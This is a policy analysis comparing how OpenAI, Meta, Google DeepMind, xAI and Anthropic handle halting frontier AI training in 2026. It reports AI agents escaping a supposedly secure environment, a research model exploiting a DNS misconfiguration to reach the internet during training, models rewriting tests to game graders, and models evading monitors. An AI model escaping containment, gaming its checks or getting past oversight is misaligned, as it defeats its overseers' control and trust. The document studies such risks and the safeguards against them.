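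On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. Some Astra training already met the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, put no limit on the wait. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted her as saying that people would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes to get there."

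On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run. It said the larger runs it had held back were for "future versions of Astra", so they were not needed for the version it was about to release.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It had also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI announced at the same time that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for the model to be released. Some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold.

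On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. It had trained the model in its largest run up to then, using more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI therefore took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out Critical capability to declaring it, and started the release two days later. Much of its case for the safeguards came from its own tests. In one, which tried to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model. In another, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.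 Despite these large improvements, Astra still complied with about one in twelve of the harmful requests in the first test, so OpenAI also relied on filters, monitoring and restricted access.

### Whether OpenAI had a Critical standard

OpenAI came closest to publishing a Critical standard in a passage of *Path to Astra* about the safeguards that models with Astra's cyber abilities need. The passage identifies two routes to severe harm. Malicious users could exploit the model, so safeguards must "robustly prevent" them from using it to attack well-protected systems. The model could also take harmful actions on its own, so OpenAI wants a very high standard of alignment, backed by safeguards that quickly detect and contain such actions.

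There are good reasons not to count this passage as a standard for Critical cyber capability, although it arguably could serve as one if the High standard is as thin as AI Lab Watch suggests. OpenAI did not present it as the standard that the halt rule mentions, and did not set a level of performance that the safeguards had to reach. Under section 4.1 of the 2025 framework, OpenAI is supposed to identify a way to measure each safeguard and a threshold for its effectiveness. The 91.5% refusal rate is a measurement, but OpenAI did not say what rate would have been too low. The passage also appeared four days after the large run had restarted.

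OpenAI could reply that the rule requires it only to specify a standard, not to publish one. It clearly had internal requirements by late August, because it restarted the large run after putting "new safety and security requirements" in place. OpenAI later described some of the controls on Astra's development in its safety overview of the model, including stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints, monitoring of everything the model did, and an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before employees could use it. Those controls may well have amounted to a Critical standard, but outsiders cannot compare them with one.

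OpenAI declared Astra Critical before it had made the expected update to its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August, it wrote that it "will evolve" the framework, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's announcement that Astra was Critical still linked to the April 2025 version. A separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had published in May 2026, explains how its practices fit laws such as SB 53 and the EU AI Act. OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

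Missing the update did not breach a firm commitment, but it meant that OpenAI had to work out what Critical safeguards should be when it already had a model that might need them, and that the people deciding what was sufficient were also preparing to release the model.

### What "halt" could mean

Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule depends on how one reads "halt further development". There are at least three plausible readings.

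**All training of the model stops.** This is the most natural reading of the rule. In 2023 OpenAI defined development as the whole range of activities that enhance the technology, which would include even a short RL run. On this reading, OpenAI broke the rule if the halt began on 7 August, because it kept training Astra wherever the work met its security requirements. But some of Astra's training taught it to refuse harmful requests more reliably and to respect security restrictions, which was part of how OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. A ban on all training would have prevented this and left the company with a more dangerous model. The 2023 version avoided the problem by exempting work that makes a model safer, and it is unclear why OpenAI left out the exemption in 2025.

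One reading of the rule is that a company must stop large runs that add capability but can continue smaller runs and safety training. That is close to what OpenAI did until 28 August. The 2023 text gives this reading some support because it distinguishes training for capability from training for safety, but the 2025 text does not make that distinction. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, the large run was already under way again. Under this reading, the run should have been on hold that day unless OpenAI had already specified its Critical standard.

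**Development stops until OpenAI has written a standard.** This reading takes the ending of the rule literally. Compliance then depends on when the halt began and when the standard existed. If the halt began on 7 August, OpenAI probably did not comply, because some Astra training continued while the standard was apparently unfinished. The company wrote on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, which suggests it was still working them out. If the halt began only with the formal declaration on 1 September, OpenAI could argue its requirements were ready by then and the halt therefore lasted no time.

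A sensible company would write the standard early so that it never has to stop, and the rule encourages this, so a halt of zero length isn't necessarily a cheat. But OpenAI also decides when to declare a model Critical. A company with that power could keep training for weeks while it "cannot rule out" the capability, finish its standard, and only then make the declaration. Bad faith isn't needed to explain the timing here, because OpenAI ran more tests between 7 August and 1 September, and the evidence it published on the later date was much stronger than what it had on the earlier one.

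Of the three readings, OpenAI's conduct best fits the one about scaling, with its internal requirements as the condition for starting again, but it fits the sentence in section 4.2 even better. OpenAI treated each piece of work separately and let it proceed once its safeguards were good enough, as one would expect of a company that requires adequate safeguards during development but doesn't think it has to halt. In a September 2026 post on AI policy, OpenAI wrote that it will slow or stop work on systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard", and that its framework requires this. That is a fair summary of section 4.2, but it leaves out the halt that should last until OpenAI has specified a standard.

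This approach is defensible, because moving a training run to a more secure cluster reduces the risk immediately, whereas a written standard protects nobody until someone implements it. But outsiders could at least ask a yes-or-no question about a full halt. They have no comparable way to check whether hundreds of separate workloads each met a requirement they haven't seen.

### What the Hugging Face incident prompted

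The halt rule may not explain all of OpenAI's pauses that summer. On 18 August the company said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the RL pause as keeping a commitment to step in when capabilities outpace safety. OpenAI also said that its changes were not solely a response to the breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

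The incident does, however, seem to have been the main cause of the two-week pause. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it paused certain training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its training infrastructure, and a news report by Seetharaman from the same day also attributes the pause to the incident. The dates also suggest this. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause began no later than 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August.

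Like Anthropic's policy, the halt rule isn't triggered by what a model has done, so the incident alone could not have required a pause. The 2025 framework covers models that tend to undermine their safeguards, but only as a "research category". If a model at High or Critical shows this tendency, OpenAI must make sure its argument for the safeguards still holds, but it doesn't have to stop training.

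| OpenAI's step | Main cause | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on risky uses of frontier models in research clusters, July | Hugging Face incident | No |
| Two-week RL pause | Hugging Face incident | Probably not |
| Pause on Astra work below the new security requirements, 7 August | Possible Critical capability | Yes, if OpenAI forecast that Astra would reach Critical |
| Hold on the largest RL run, until 28 August | Both | Unclear, as the run was for future versions of Astra |
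| Stronger safeguards before release, September | Critical capability | Yes |

The incident affected how much protection section 4.2 called for, even though it did not trigger the halt rule. The agents had escaped from an environment that OpenAI believed was secure, which was a reason to doubt that similar environments would contain Astra.

### The pause in late September

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*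 from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

This pause was shorter than the one in the summer but broader, because it covered evaluation as well as training and was not limited to RL. It came closer to a halt than anything OpenAI did when it found Critical capability in Astra. But the halt rule doesn't seem to have prompted this pause either. Under section 4.2, OpenAI must review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, but training can continue during the review.

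OpenAI has since made it easier to stop research workloads quickly. IT之家 describes a system called Control Room that can cut off further model output from these workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system acts on the shared infrastructure, so it works even if a research team has not built its own way to shut down.

### Safety cases before further RL

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a different kind of rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI may be too unpredictable for equally rigorous arguments.

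Under the proposal, OpenAI could not continue an RL run until someone had made the case that the run is safe, whereas the halt rule lets it train a model until someone finds that the model has reached Critical. The proposed requirement would apply whatever the model's capability score, and it would also cover bad behaviour, which the halt rule does not. It would not apply to pretraining.

The Chinese journalist 卜淑情 describes the intended process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The team responsible for a run writes the safety case, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. A member of another team then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the first team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the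 run.

Training can also stop after approval. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. In August, by contrast, staff were only "expected" to pause a suspicious activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to activate a plan for pausing every run that relies on that safety case.

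A veto for each reviewer is a stronger check than the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations under the 2025 framework. But all the reviewers named in the guidelines work for OpenAI, and at least the research leaders have an interest in the training going ahead. The guidelines also don't specify how convincing a safety case has to be.

At the end of September, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and working on a framework to codify them. By 18 November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI announced these substantial changes in practice in blog posts, which it can revise more easily than its Preparedness Framework,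 and there is no sign that it had replaced the 2025 version of that framework by then.

OpenAI has also called for rules that would bind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a proposal by OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, for a series of shared capability limits. At each limit, developers would have to show that adequate safeguards are in place before going further. This is closer to OpenAI's 2023 rule than to its 2025 rule, because specifying the safeguards would not be enough. OpenAI has not yet said where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

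## When Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI say development must stop

Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI have each published a provision that could require them to stop developing a model, and each has since rewritten its framework. Meta dropped the word "stop" but still sets conditions for continuing development. Google DeepMind deleted its provision for pausing development, and xAI adopted a broad rule from EU guidance.

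### Meta's 2025 rule

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk. Meta would not release a high-risk model outside the company, but it could keep training one. Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

A model was critical only if it met two conditions. First, it had to "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, a sequence of events that might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In one such scenario, a small group with little training masters the laboratory work behind a known biological weapon. Second, Meta had to be unable to mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". The scenarios covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control.

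The mitigation condition made a rule about training depend on Meta's plans for release. Suppose a model could guide an amateur through building a weapon. If Meta planned to publish the weights, it could not rely on refusal training, because anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. If Meta planned to offer the model only through its own apps, with filters on dangerous questions, it might judge the risk mitigated and continue developing the model. This makes sense for misuse by customers but less sense for theft, since someone could steal the weights whatever Meta planned to do with them.

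When a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and investigate whether anything else still prevented the catastrophe. If it found another barrier, such as a restricted ingredient the attackers would still need, it would add that barrier to the framework as a new scenario and assess the model again. The model could then drop to high risk, and development could resume. If Meta found none, it would not develop the model further until it had "identified" adequate mitigations, though, as with OpenAI's halt, these did not have to be working yet.

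Meta defined development as training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model before release. Read literally, its rule for stopping development would therefore also have stopped safety training and testing, as OpenAI's 2025 rule would.

### Why a rival's model could defeat the test

Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. A model counted as critical only if the threat scenario "would not occur" without it.

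Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that can guide a small group through making a weapon, and the group can get access to either. Meta's model does not uniquely enable the scenario, because without it the group would use the rival's. The same reasoning applies to the rival's model, so if both companies applied the test, neither would have to stop, even if the attack was possible only because of their models.

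The rival's model need not be as good as Meta's. Suppose the group has a 10% chance of success with the rival's model and a 30% chance with Meta's. Meta's model would triple the risk, but the attack could still happen without it. Meta's high-risk category did cover models that gave attackers "significant uplift", but Meta's framework only banned releasing those models and didn't require training to stop.

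A rival's model would matter less if attackers couldn't use it, for instance because the rival offered it only to vetted customers. But a single comparable model with published weights could permanently keep the rule from applying, because nobody can recall the copies. So in practice, the rule could stop Meta only if its model was clearly more capable than any other model attackers could obtain.

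Rivals could also affect which catastrophes the framework covered. Meta included an outcome only if it was "net new", meaning people could not already bring it about with existing tools and resources. The 2025 text did not exclude other companies' AI models from those tools. Once a rival's public model had made a type of attack affordable, Meta could have argued that the attack no longer belonged in the framework.

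The argument for a test like this is similar to Anthropic's argument for making its promise to pause depend on competitors. It has a similar problem, because every company can make the same argument by citing the others.

### Meta's 2026 revision

On 7 April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the 2025 document that METR had listed in December 2025. According to its change log, Meta changed the measure for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". In the introduction, Meta no longer promises to stop development, only to implement the measures in its table of risk thresholds.

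The new rule is stricter than the old one in two respects, although it looks like a retreat. First, the trigger is broader. A model is now critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which means being "a material factor" in the outcome. Two companies' models can both be material factors, so Meta's model can now be critical even if a rival already has a similar one. Meta also changed the "net new" criterion to compare an outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI. The uniqueness test is now only an alternative trigger, which applies when deploying a model could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

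The condition for continuing is also more demanding, because identifying a safeguard is no longer enough. In the text below the table, Meta writes that it will continue developing a critical model only if its risk assessments are complete and its safeguards are "defined, implemented and validated" to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If either requirement is unmet, development must still stop.

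The table is looser than the text. It allows Meta to proceed with development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase it doesn't define. It sets a stricter standard for deployment, which requires moderate or lower risk, so the difference may well be deliberate. If a model in training turned out to pose a critical risk, Meta's staff could cite the table to justify continuing, even though the text supports stopping.

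Security restrictions might halt development anyway. Meta says the limits needed on access to a critical model's weights are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development involves a larger team. But it promises those limits only as far as they are technically feasible and "commercially practicable", and a company could easily decide that shutting most of its researchers out of its best model is not practicable.

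The new framework also covers loss of control, including a model disabling the systems that monitor it or changing its behaviour to get past them. Meta first tests whether a model has the relevant abilities. If the model also shows them in more realistic tests, Meta analyses it further to decide whether it is high-risk or critical. Meta also considers how inclined a model is to deceive or misbehave. Bad behaviour during training could therefore contribute to a halt at Meta, whereas the halt rules at Anthropic and OpenAI depend on capability.

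A halt also depends on Meta noticing the danger in time. The company monitors a model's abilities throughout development and uses the results to decide when to test further, but it does not commit to a fixed set of tests or a schedule. It "typically" repeats its evaluations when a model is near the end of training or has finished it, so there may be little or no training left to stop.

### How Google DeepMind's hold disappeared

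Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, the company planned to run "early warning" tests that a model would pass some distance before it reached such a level. It aimed to repeat them at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

Google DeepMind wrote that if a model passed its early warning tests before the right safeguards were ready, it would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", which might be more precise tests. Allowing for more tests was sensible, because a model can pass an early warning test while still well short of a threshold, and a more precise test might show that training could safely continue for a while. Both options were meant to ensure that no model would reach a threshold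 without appropriate security, or be in use beyond it without appropriate safeguards.

Version 2.0, released in February 2025, covered models that had set off an alert and posed risks that readily available mitigations might not be enough to address. For such a model, Google DeepMind's response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until the company could apply adequate mitigations. This version made it clearer when a hold would end, but it changed "would" to "may", so it committed the company to very little.

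Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) omits the sentence from its passage on response plans but keeps the one that had followed it, about testing models that are still far from a threshold. Version 3.1 (2026) contains no provision for a hold, and its list of changes since the previous version doesn't mention one.

| Version | Date | Provision on holding development |
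|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | "Would" put development or deployment on hold, or add protocols |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Response plan "may involve" a hold |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Removed from the response plan |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | None |

In the current version of its framework, Google DeepMind says it aims to share relevant information with government authorities if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. That could be useful, particularly if a government had the power to intervene, but the company does not promise to stop training while it waits for an answer.

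### What Google DeepMind approves, and when

Google DeepMind now focuses its approvals on the use of a model. When a model reaches a threshold, the company develops safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. If the threshold is one of the critical levels, the company also writes a safety case. An internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model.

For models that reach its thresholds for AI research or misalignment, Google DeepMind also requires approval before "high-risk" internal deployment. The company's examples are security infrastructure and the automation of AI research. In version 3.0, the acceptance criteria covered "large scale" internal deployment instead. The change makes sense, because a small team using a model to build the company's security systems could do more damage than thousands of employees using it to draft emails.

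In its summary of when it accepts a risk, Google DeepMind writes that it requires deployment safeguards for release and, where relevant, high-risk internal use, but "not further development". If, halfway through reinforcement learning, a model became able to speed up AI research substantially, the company could finish the run and even begin another without a safety case, as long as nobody released the model or put it to a high-risk use.

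Security is the one area where Google DeepMind comes close to a rule for halting development. It treats adequate protection of the weights as a condition of acceptable risk for further development as well as for deployment, but does not specify what happens to a training run if security falls short. It can also accept less security than it recommends, for example if its protection matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. For AI that could fully automate a research team's work, the company recommends very strong security but emphasises that the whole industry must adopt it.

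There is a good argument for concentrating on security to prevent misuse during training. Before customers can use a model, someone who wants to misuse it would mainly have to steal it or work at the company. Google DeepMind considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insiders at its current misuse thresholds.

The argument is weaker for a model that is itself dangerous. During RL, a model may run code and use tools before anyone has deployed it. For instance, OpenAI's research model gained internet access during training in September 2026. Google DeepMind defines internal deployment as releasing a model to employees for internal use, which doesn't seem to include running it in a training environment. Version 3.1 of its framework has a threshold for models whose stealth and awareness of their situation might let them undermine human control. Once a model reaches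 that threshold, the company will periodically assess the risk, but the required safeguards again apply to deployment. Google DeepMind also writes that it applies mitigations throughout training. These may be good, but the framework doesn't make continued training depend on them.

### The source of xAI's rule

In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) writes that it "will only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Systemic risks here are those that could harm public health, safety, security or society as a whole.

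The wording comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. In its footnotes, xAI credits the Code's Safety and Security chapter for its terminology and four areas of risk. The sequence of steps also matches the Code's. An example framework that METR (2025) drew mainly from that chapter moves in the same order, from identifying risks to analysing them and then deciding whether to accept them.

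The Code's rule on proceeding is almost identical to xAI's, but they differ on what a company does when it finds the risks unacceptable. Under the Code, it will withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. xAI promises "appropriate measures" before it proceeds, but says it "may" limit a model's full abilities to trusted partners, give different features to different kinds of user, or repeat the assessment. The first two steps concern who can use a finished model, so they would do nothing about a danger that arises during training.

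xAI gives several criteria for "acceptable", but none that an outsider could apply. It considers the scale and probability of harm and whether its safeguards are sufficient for the level of risk. It reviews "risk tiers" for each area and adds a safety margin, but the framework doesn't set out the tiers or the size of the margin. The final decision is an overall judgement that also takes into account how reliable the tests were. Two careful people could follow this procedure with the same test results and reach opposite conclusions.

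xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set acceptance criteria for deployment, some of them numerical, such as a maximum dishonesty rate on MASK. The 2026 rule also covers development, but it has no numbers, so it is harder to check.

It is also unclear when xAI would decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. xAI describes its evaluations as a precondition for releasing a model to the public, and it promises a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It may carry out smaller evaluations at other times, such as after a serious incident or when it has reason to think the basis for accepting a risk has changed, but it does not list the start of a large training run among them. If xAI completed its annual assessment in January and began training a much more capable model in February, it might not have to decide whether the new model's risks were acceptable until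 it was ready to release the model, and by then the promise about development would have had no effect on the model's training.

### Trigger, decision-maker and exception

| | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Continued development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Inadequate security for a model at a threshold, with no stated halt | xAI has not found the systemic risks acceptable |
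| Decision-maker | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | An unnamed governance body for deployment; nobody specified for training | Nobody specified |
| Exception | None for competitors, but the table allows undefined "acceptable" risk | Security may match that of similar models, or the benefits of publishing weights may outweigh the risks | None stated |

As worded, xAI's rule is the strictest. xAI may not proceed until it has found the risks acceptable, whereas Meta can develop a model until it finds that the model is critical. Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, xAI's has no exception for careless competitors. But xAI can define "acceptable" as it goes along, so it has little need for such an exception.

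Meta's rule is more likely to stop a training run, because it has a better-defined trigger and names the people who apply it. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model's risk level. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, so the two are not independent. The framework doesn't specify who approves resuming development after a halt. Meta is developing a protocol for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish, but the reports will ultimately go to the same two officials and the company's internal governance team.

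## Training methods listed as safeguards

All five developers have at some point listed a training method as a safeguard, and most of these methods teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The developers mention alignment training, which concerns the model's own goals, less often, and usually as something they might do.

### Refusal training

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the firmest provision of this kind. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to meet at least the ASL-2 standard for every model, which included "harmlessness training". This meant training models to refuse requests to help cause harm. Anthropic named one method, Constitutional AI, and allowed "other improved techniques".

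In Constitutional AI, as Anthropic first described it in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and the developer fine-tunes it on the rewritten answers. An AI grader then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its preferences provide the scores for reinforcement learning.

The ASL-2 standard also covered fine-tuning by customers, which can undo a model's refusals. Anthropic filtered the data used in its fine-tuning products and ran automated tests to check that the model was still harmless afterwards. It made exceptions only for a few very low-risk projects involving company staff. But the standard didn't specify how often a model had to refuse.

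For ASL-3, Anthropic set a stricter standard for results but was less specific about methods. Its testers had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic mentioned refusal techniques only as an example of one layer of defence.

Anthropic doesn't name harmlessness training or Constitutional AI in version 3.4 of its policy. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but none of those it lists is a training method. The list includes filters at least as robust as the company's first "Constitutional Classifiers", which are separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic doesn't present the list as complete, and it probably still uses refusal training. Its Alignment Science Blog, for example, describes adding tools to the RL environments in which it trains models to be harmless.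 But Anthropic could now stop this training without amending the policy.

OpenAI gives the longest list of methods against misuse. In an appendix to its 2025 framework, it gives examples of measures it "could consider", including training a model to refuse high-risk tasks, filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and "unlearning" (removing such knowledge after the model has acquired it). Another example is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model with deceptive prompts and trains it to withstand them. For testing these methods, OpenAI's examples are expert attackers, public benchmarks, and rewards for outsiders who find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

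Google DeepMind uses the terms "safety fine-tuning" and "safety post-training" (post-training is any training after pretraining). When a model reaches a misuse threshold, the company develops a set of safeguards that "may include" safety post-training. It doesn't define the term, but it gives a model's refusal rate together with its resistance to jailbreaks as an example of evidence that safeguards work. Meta's 2025 framework listed fine-tuning as an example of a mitigation, which is vaguer because fine-tuning can also teach a model to write better code.

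xAI defines "safety training" as training its models to recognise and decline harmful requests, and it applies this "as appropriate". It makes a firmer promise elsewhere in the document, that it "will continue to train" its models to resist helping with highly injurious misuse. It also trains them to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. However, xAI reserves the right to change its approach in order to improve it.

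xAI also blurs the distinction between refusal and alignment. It observes that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data, and calls this "incidental alignment". The observation may well be correct, but it is about refusals, not about the model's own goals.

### Alignment training

OpenAI treats a malicious user and a misaligned model as separate dangers. To argue that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm, OpenAI can rely on five kinds of claim, two of which are about what training has achieved:

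- **Value alignment** means that a model consistently applies human values in new situations, even without instructions, and shows "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming.
- **Instruction alignment** means that a model consistently understands and follows its instructions, even vague ones, and that those instructions rule out severe harm.

Suppose an employee asks a model to free up space on a server, and the quickest way is to delete the only backup of a hospital's records. A value-aligned model would leave the backup alone even if nobody had mentioned it, while an instruction-aligned model would do so only if its standing instructions covered the case, for example by forbidding it to destroy important data.

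The other three claims are that the model can't carry out harmful tasks autonomously, that people and other AI systems would catch it, and that it has no means of acting. For each way a model could cause severe harm, OpenAI needs to establish only one of the five claims. It could satisfy this part of its framework without alignment training, for instance by keeping the model in a sufficiently secure container.

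OpenAI's Appendix C.2 gives little detail about methods for value alignment. One entry, "generalization from specified or trained values", describes a hoped-for result more than a method. Another is steering, which can change a model's internal activity while it runs, without further training. The entries for instruction alignment are more concrete and include training a model to follow an order of priority when instructions conflict, obey OpenAI's Model Spec (its public document on how models should behave), avoid unnecessary risks, and judge how uncertain its answers are.

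OpenAI warns readers not to treat these examples as "a definitive checklist" and adds that many of the techniques need further research. At the High threshold for cyberattacks, it requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. But at the High threshold for AI self-improvement, its guidelines call only for security controls, even though part of OpenAI's concern about self-improvement is that people could lose control of the system. OpenAI may require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model can also cause severe harm over a long series of actions without human direction.

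Google DeepMind explicitly lists "alignment training" among the measures that its safeguards "may include" for models that reach its thresholds for AI research or misalignment. Other examples are monitoring, auditing, and limits on what a model can do. The company says it will follow its process for developing and reviewing safeguards, but it does not specify which safeguards will result. It also classes alignment training as a deployment mitigation, although the training takes place before deployment. If the company skips this training, the framework therefore gives it no reason to reconsider until it wants to release the model or put it to a high-risk internal use.

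The results of alignment training can still affect Google DeepMind's decision. At its lower threshold for misalignment, the company can accept the risk if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. This gives the company a reason to train its models well, but it also makes the decision depend heavily on its ability to detect those tendencies.

xAI describes training against deception and sycophancy as part of its current practice on loss of control. Anthropic names no method of alignment training. The safety argument it recommends at its threshold for automated research partly concerns a model's goals, but Anthropic expects developers to support it with internal restrictions, monitoring, and evidence that models lack a tendency to deceive.

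| Framework | Refusal training | Alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Harmlessness training, such as Constitutional AI ("must", as part of ASL-2) | No method named |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No method named | No method named, but checks on training ("will") |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Refusals, data filtering, unlearning, adversarial training ("could") | Training on instructions, the Model Spec, risk and uncertainty ("could") |
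| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Safety post-training ("may include") | Alignment training ("may include") |
| Meta, 2025 | Fine-tuning, as an example | Loss of control not covered |
| xAI, 2026 | Safety training ("as appropriate", "will continue") | Training against deception and sycophancy (described as current practice) |

### Anthropic's checks on its own training

Anthropic plans to log its AI development and search the logs for departures from Claude's constitution, which would let it check training without prescribing a method. The search might find an RL environment that rewards misleading a customer, although the constitution calls for honesty.

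The logging plan is one of Anthropic's measures for models that reach its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic writes that it "will" do this, but according to a footnote, the table column containing the plan only summarises commitments from elsewhere and adds no "separate or additional plans". No other section of the policy includes the logging plan, so it presumably rests on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are not hard commitments.

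Anthropic can change the roadmap, but it says it will strive not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it. It must also disclose changes to the roadmap and missed goals in its Risk Reports. If it gave up on the logs, it would have to say so publicly, but it would not have to stop training.

In July 2026, under the heading "Upholding Claude's Constitution", Anthropic set a roadmap goal of running a systematic process for overseeing its training data, to evaluate how well the data fitted the constitution. It also planned regular assessments of Claude's behaviour and tendencies. The target date was 1 October, and Anthropic retired the goal and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. Anthropic also removes goals it has completed, so the removal doesn't by itself mean that the goal failed. The policy also includes the assessments of Claude's behaviour, but not the specific process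 for overseeing training data.

In its roadmap, Anthropic still describes the broader aim of its alignment work as ensuring that its models consistently behave in line with the constitution and do not cause harm autonomously. The constitution is public, so outsiders can compare the models with it, which makes it more useful than a general promise of good values. But they can compare only the behaviour they see, because the training data is private.

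### OpenAI's methods outside its framework

When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, it wrote that it was strengthening alignment, monitoring and containment across all stages of training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company was applying its core alignment techniques to more stages of reinforcement learning runs on its most capable models, training models to be more honest, and improving its reward models, the AI graders that score a model's outputs. Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* adds that OpenAI wanted to reduce deception, attempts to exploit weak oversight, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

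Reward hacking shows why alignment training may need to happen during RL and not just afterwards. Suppose a model has to repair a program, and the grader checks only whether the program passes its tests. If the model rewrites the tests so that anything passes, it gets full marks, and training makes it more likely to do the same again. A better reward model would detect the change and give a low score. But if it detected only obvious cheating, training could favour subtler cheating.

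OpenAI's account is more informative than Appendix C.2 because it identifies a stage of training and particular kinds of bad behaviour. But it is less exact than the company's account of monitoring, and its promise to use alignment techniques at "more stages" is much harder to check. Help Net Security reports that monitoring applies to all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

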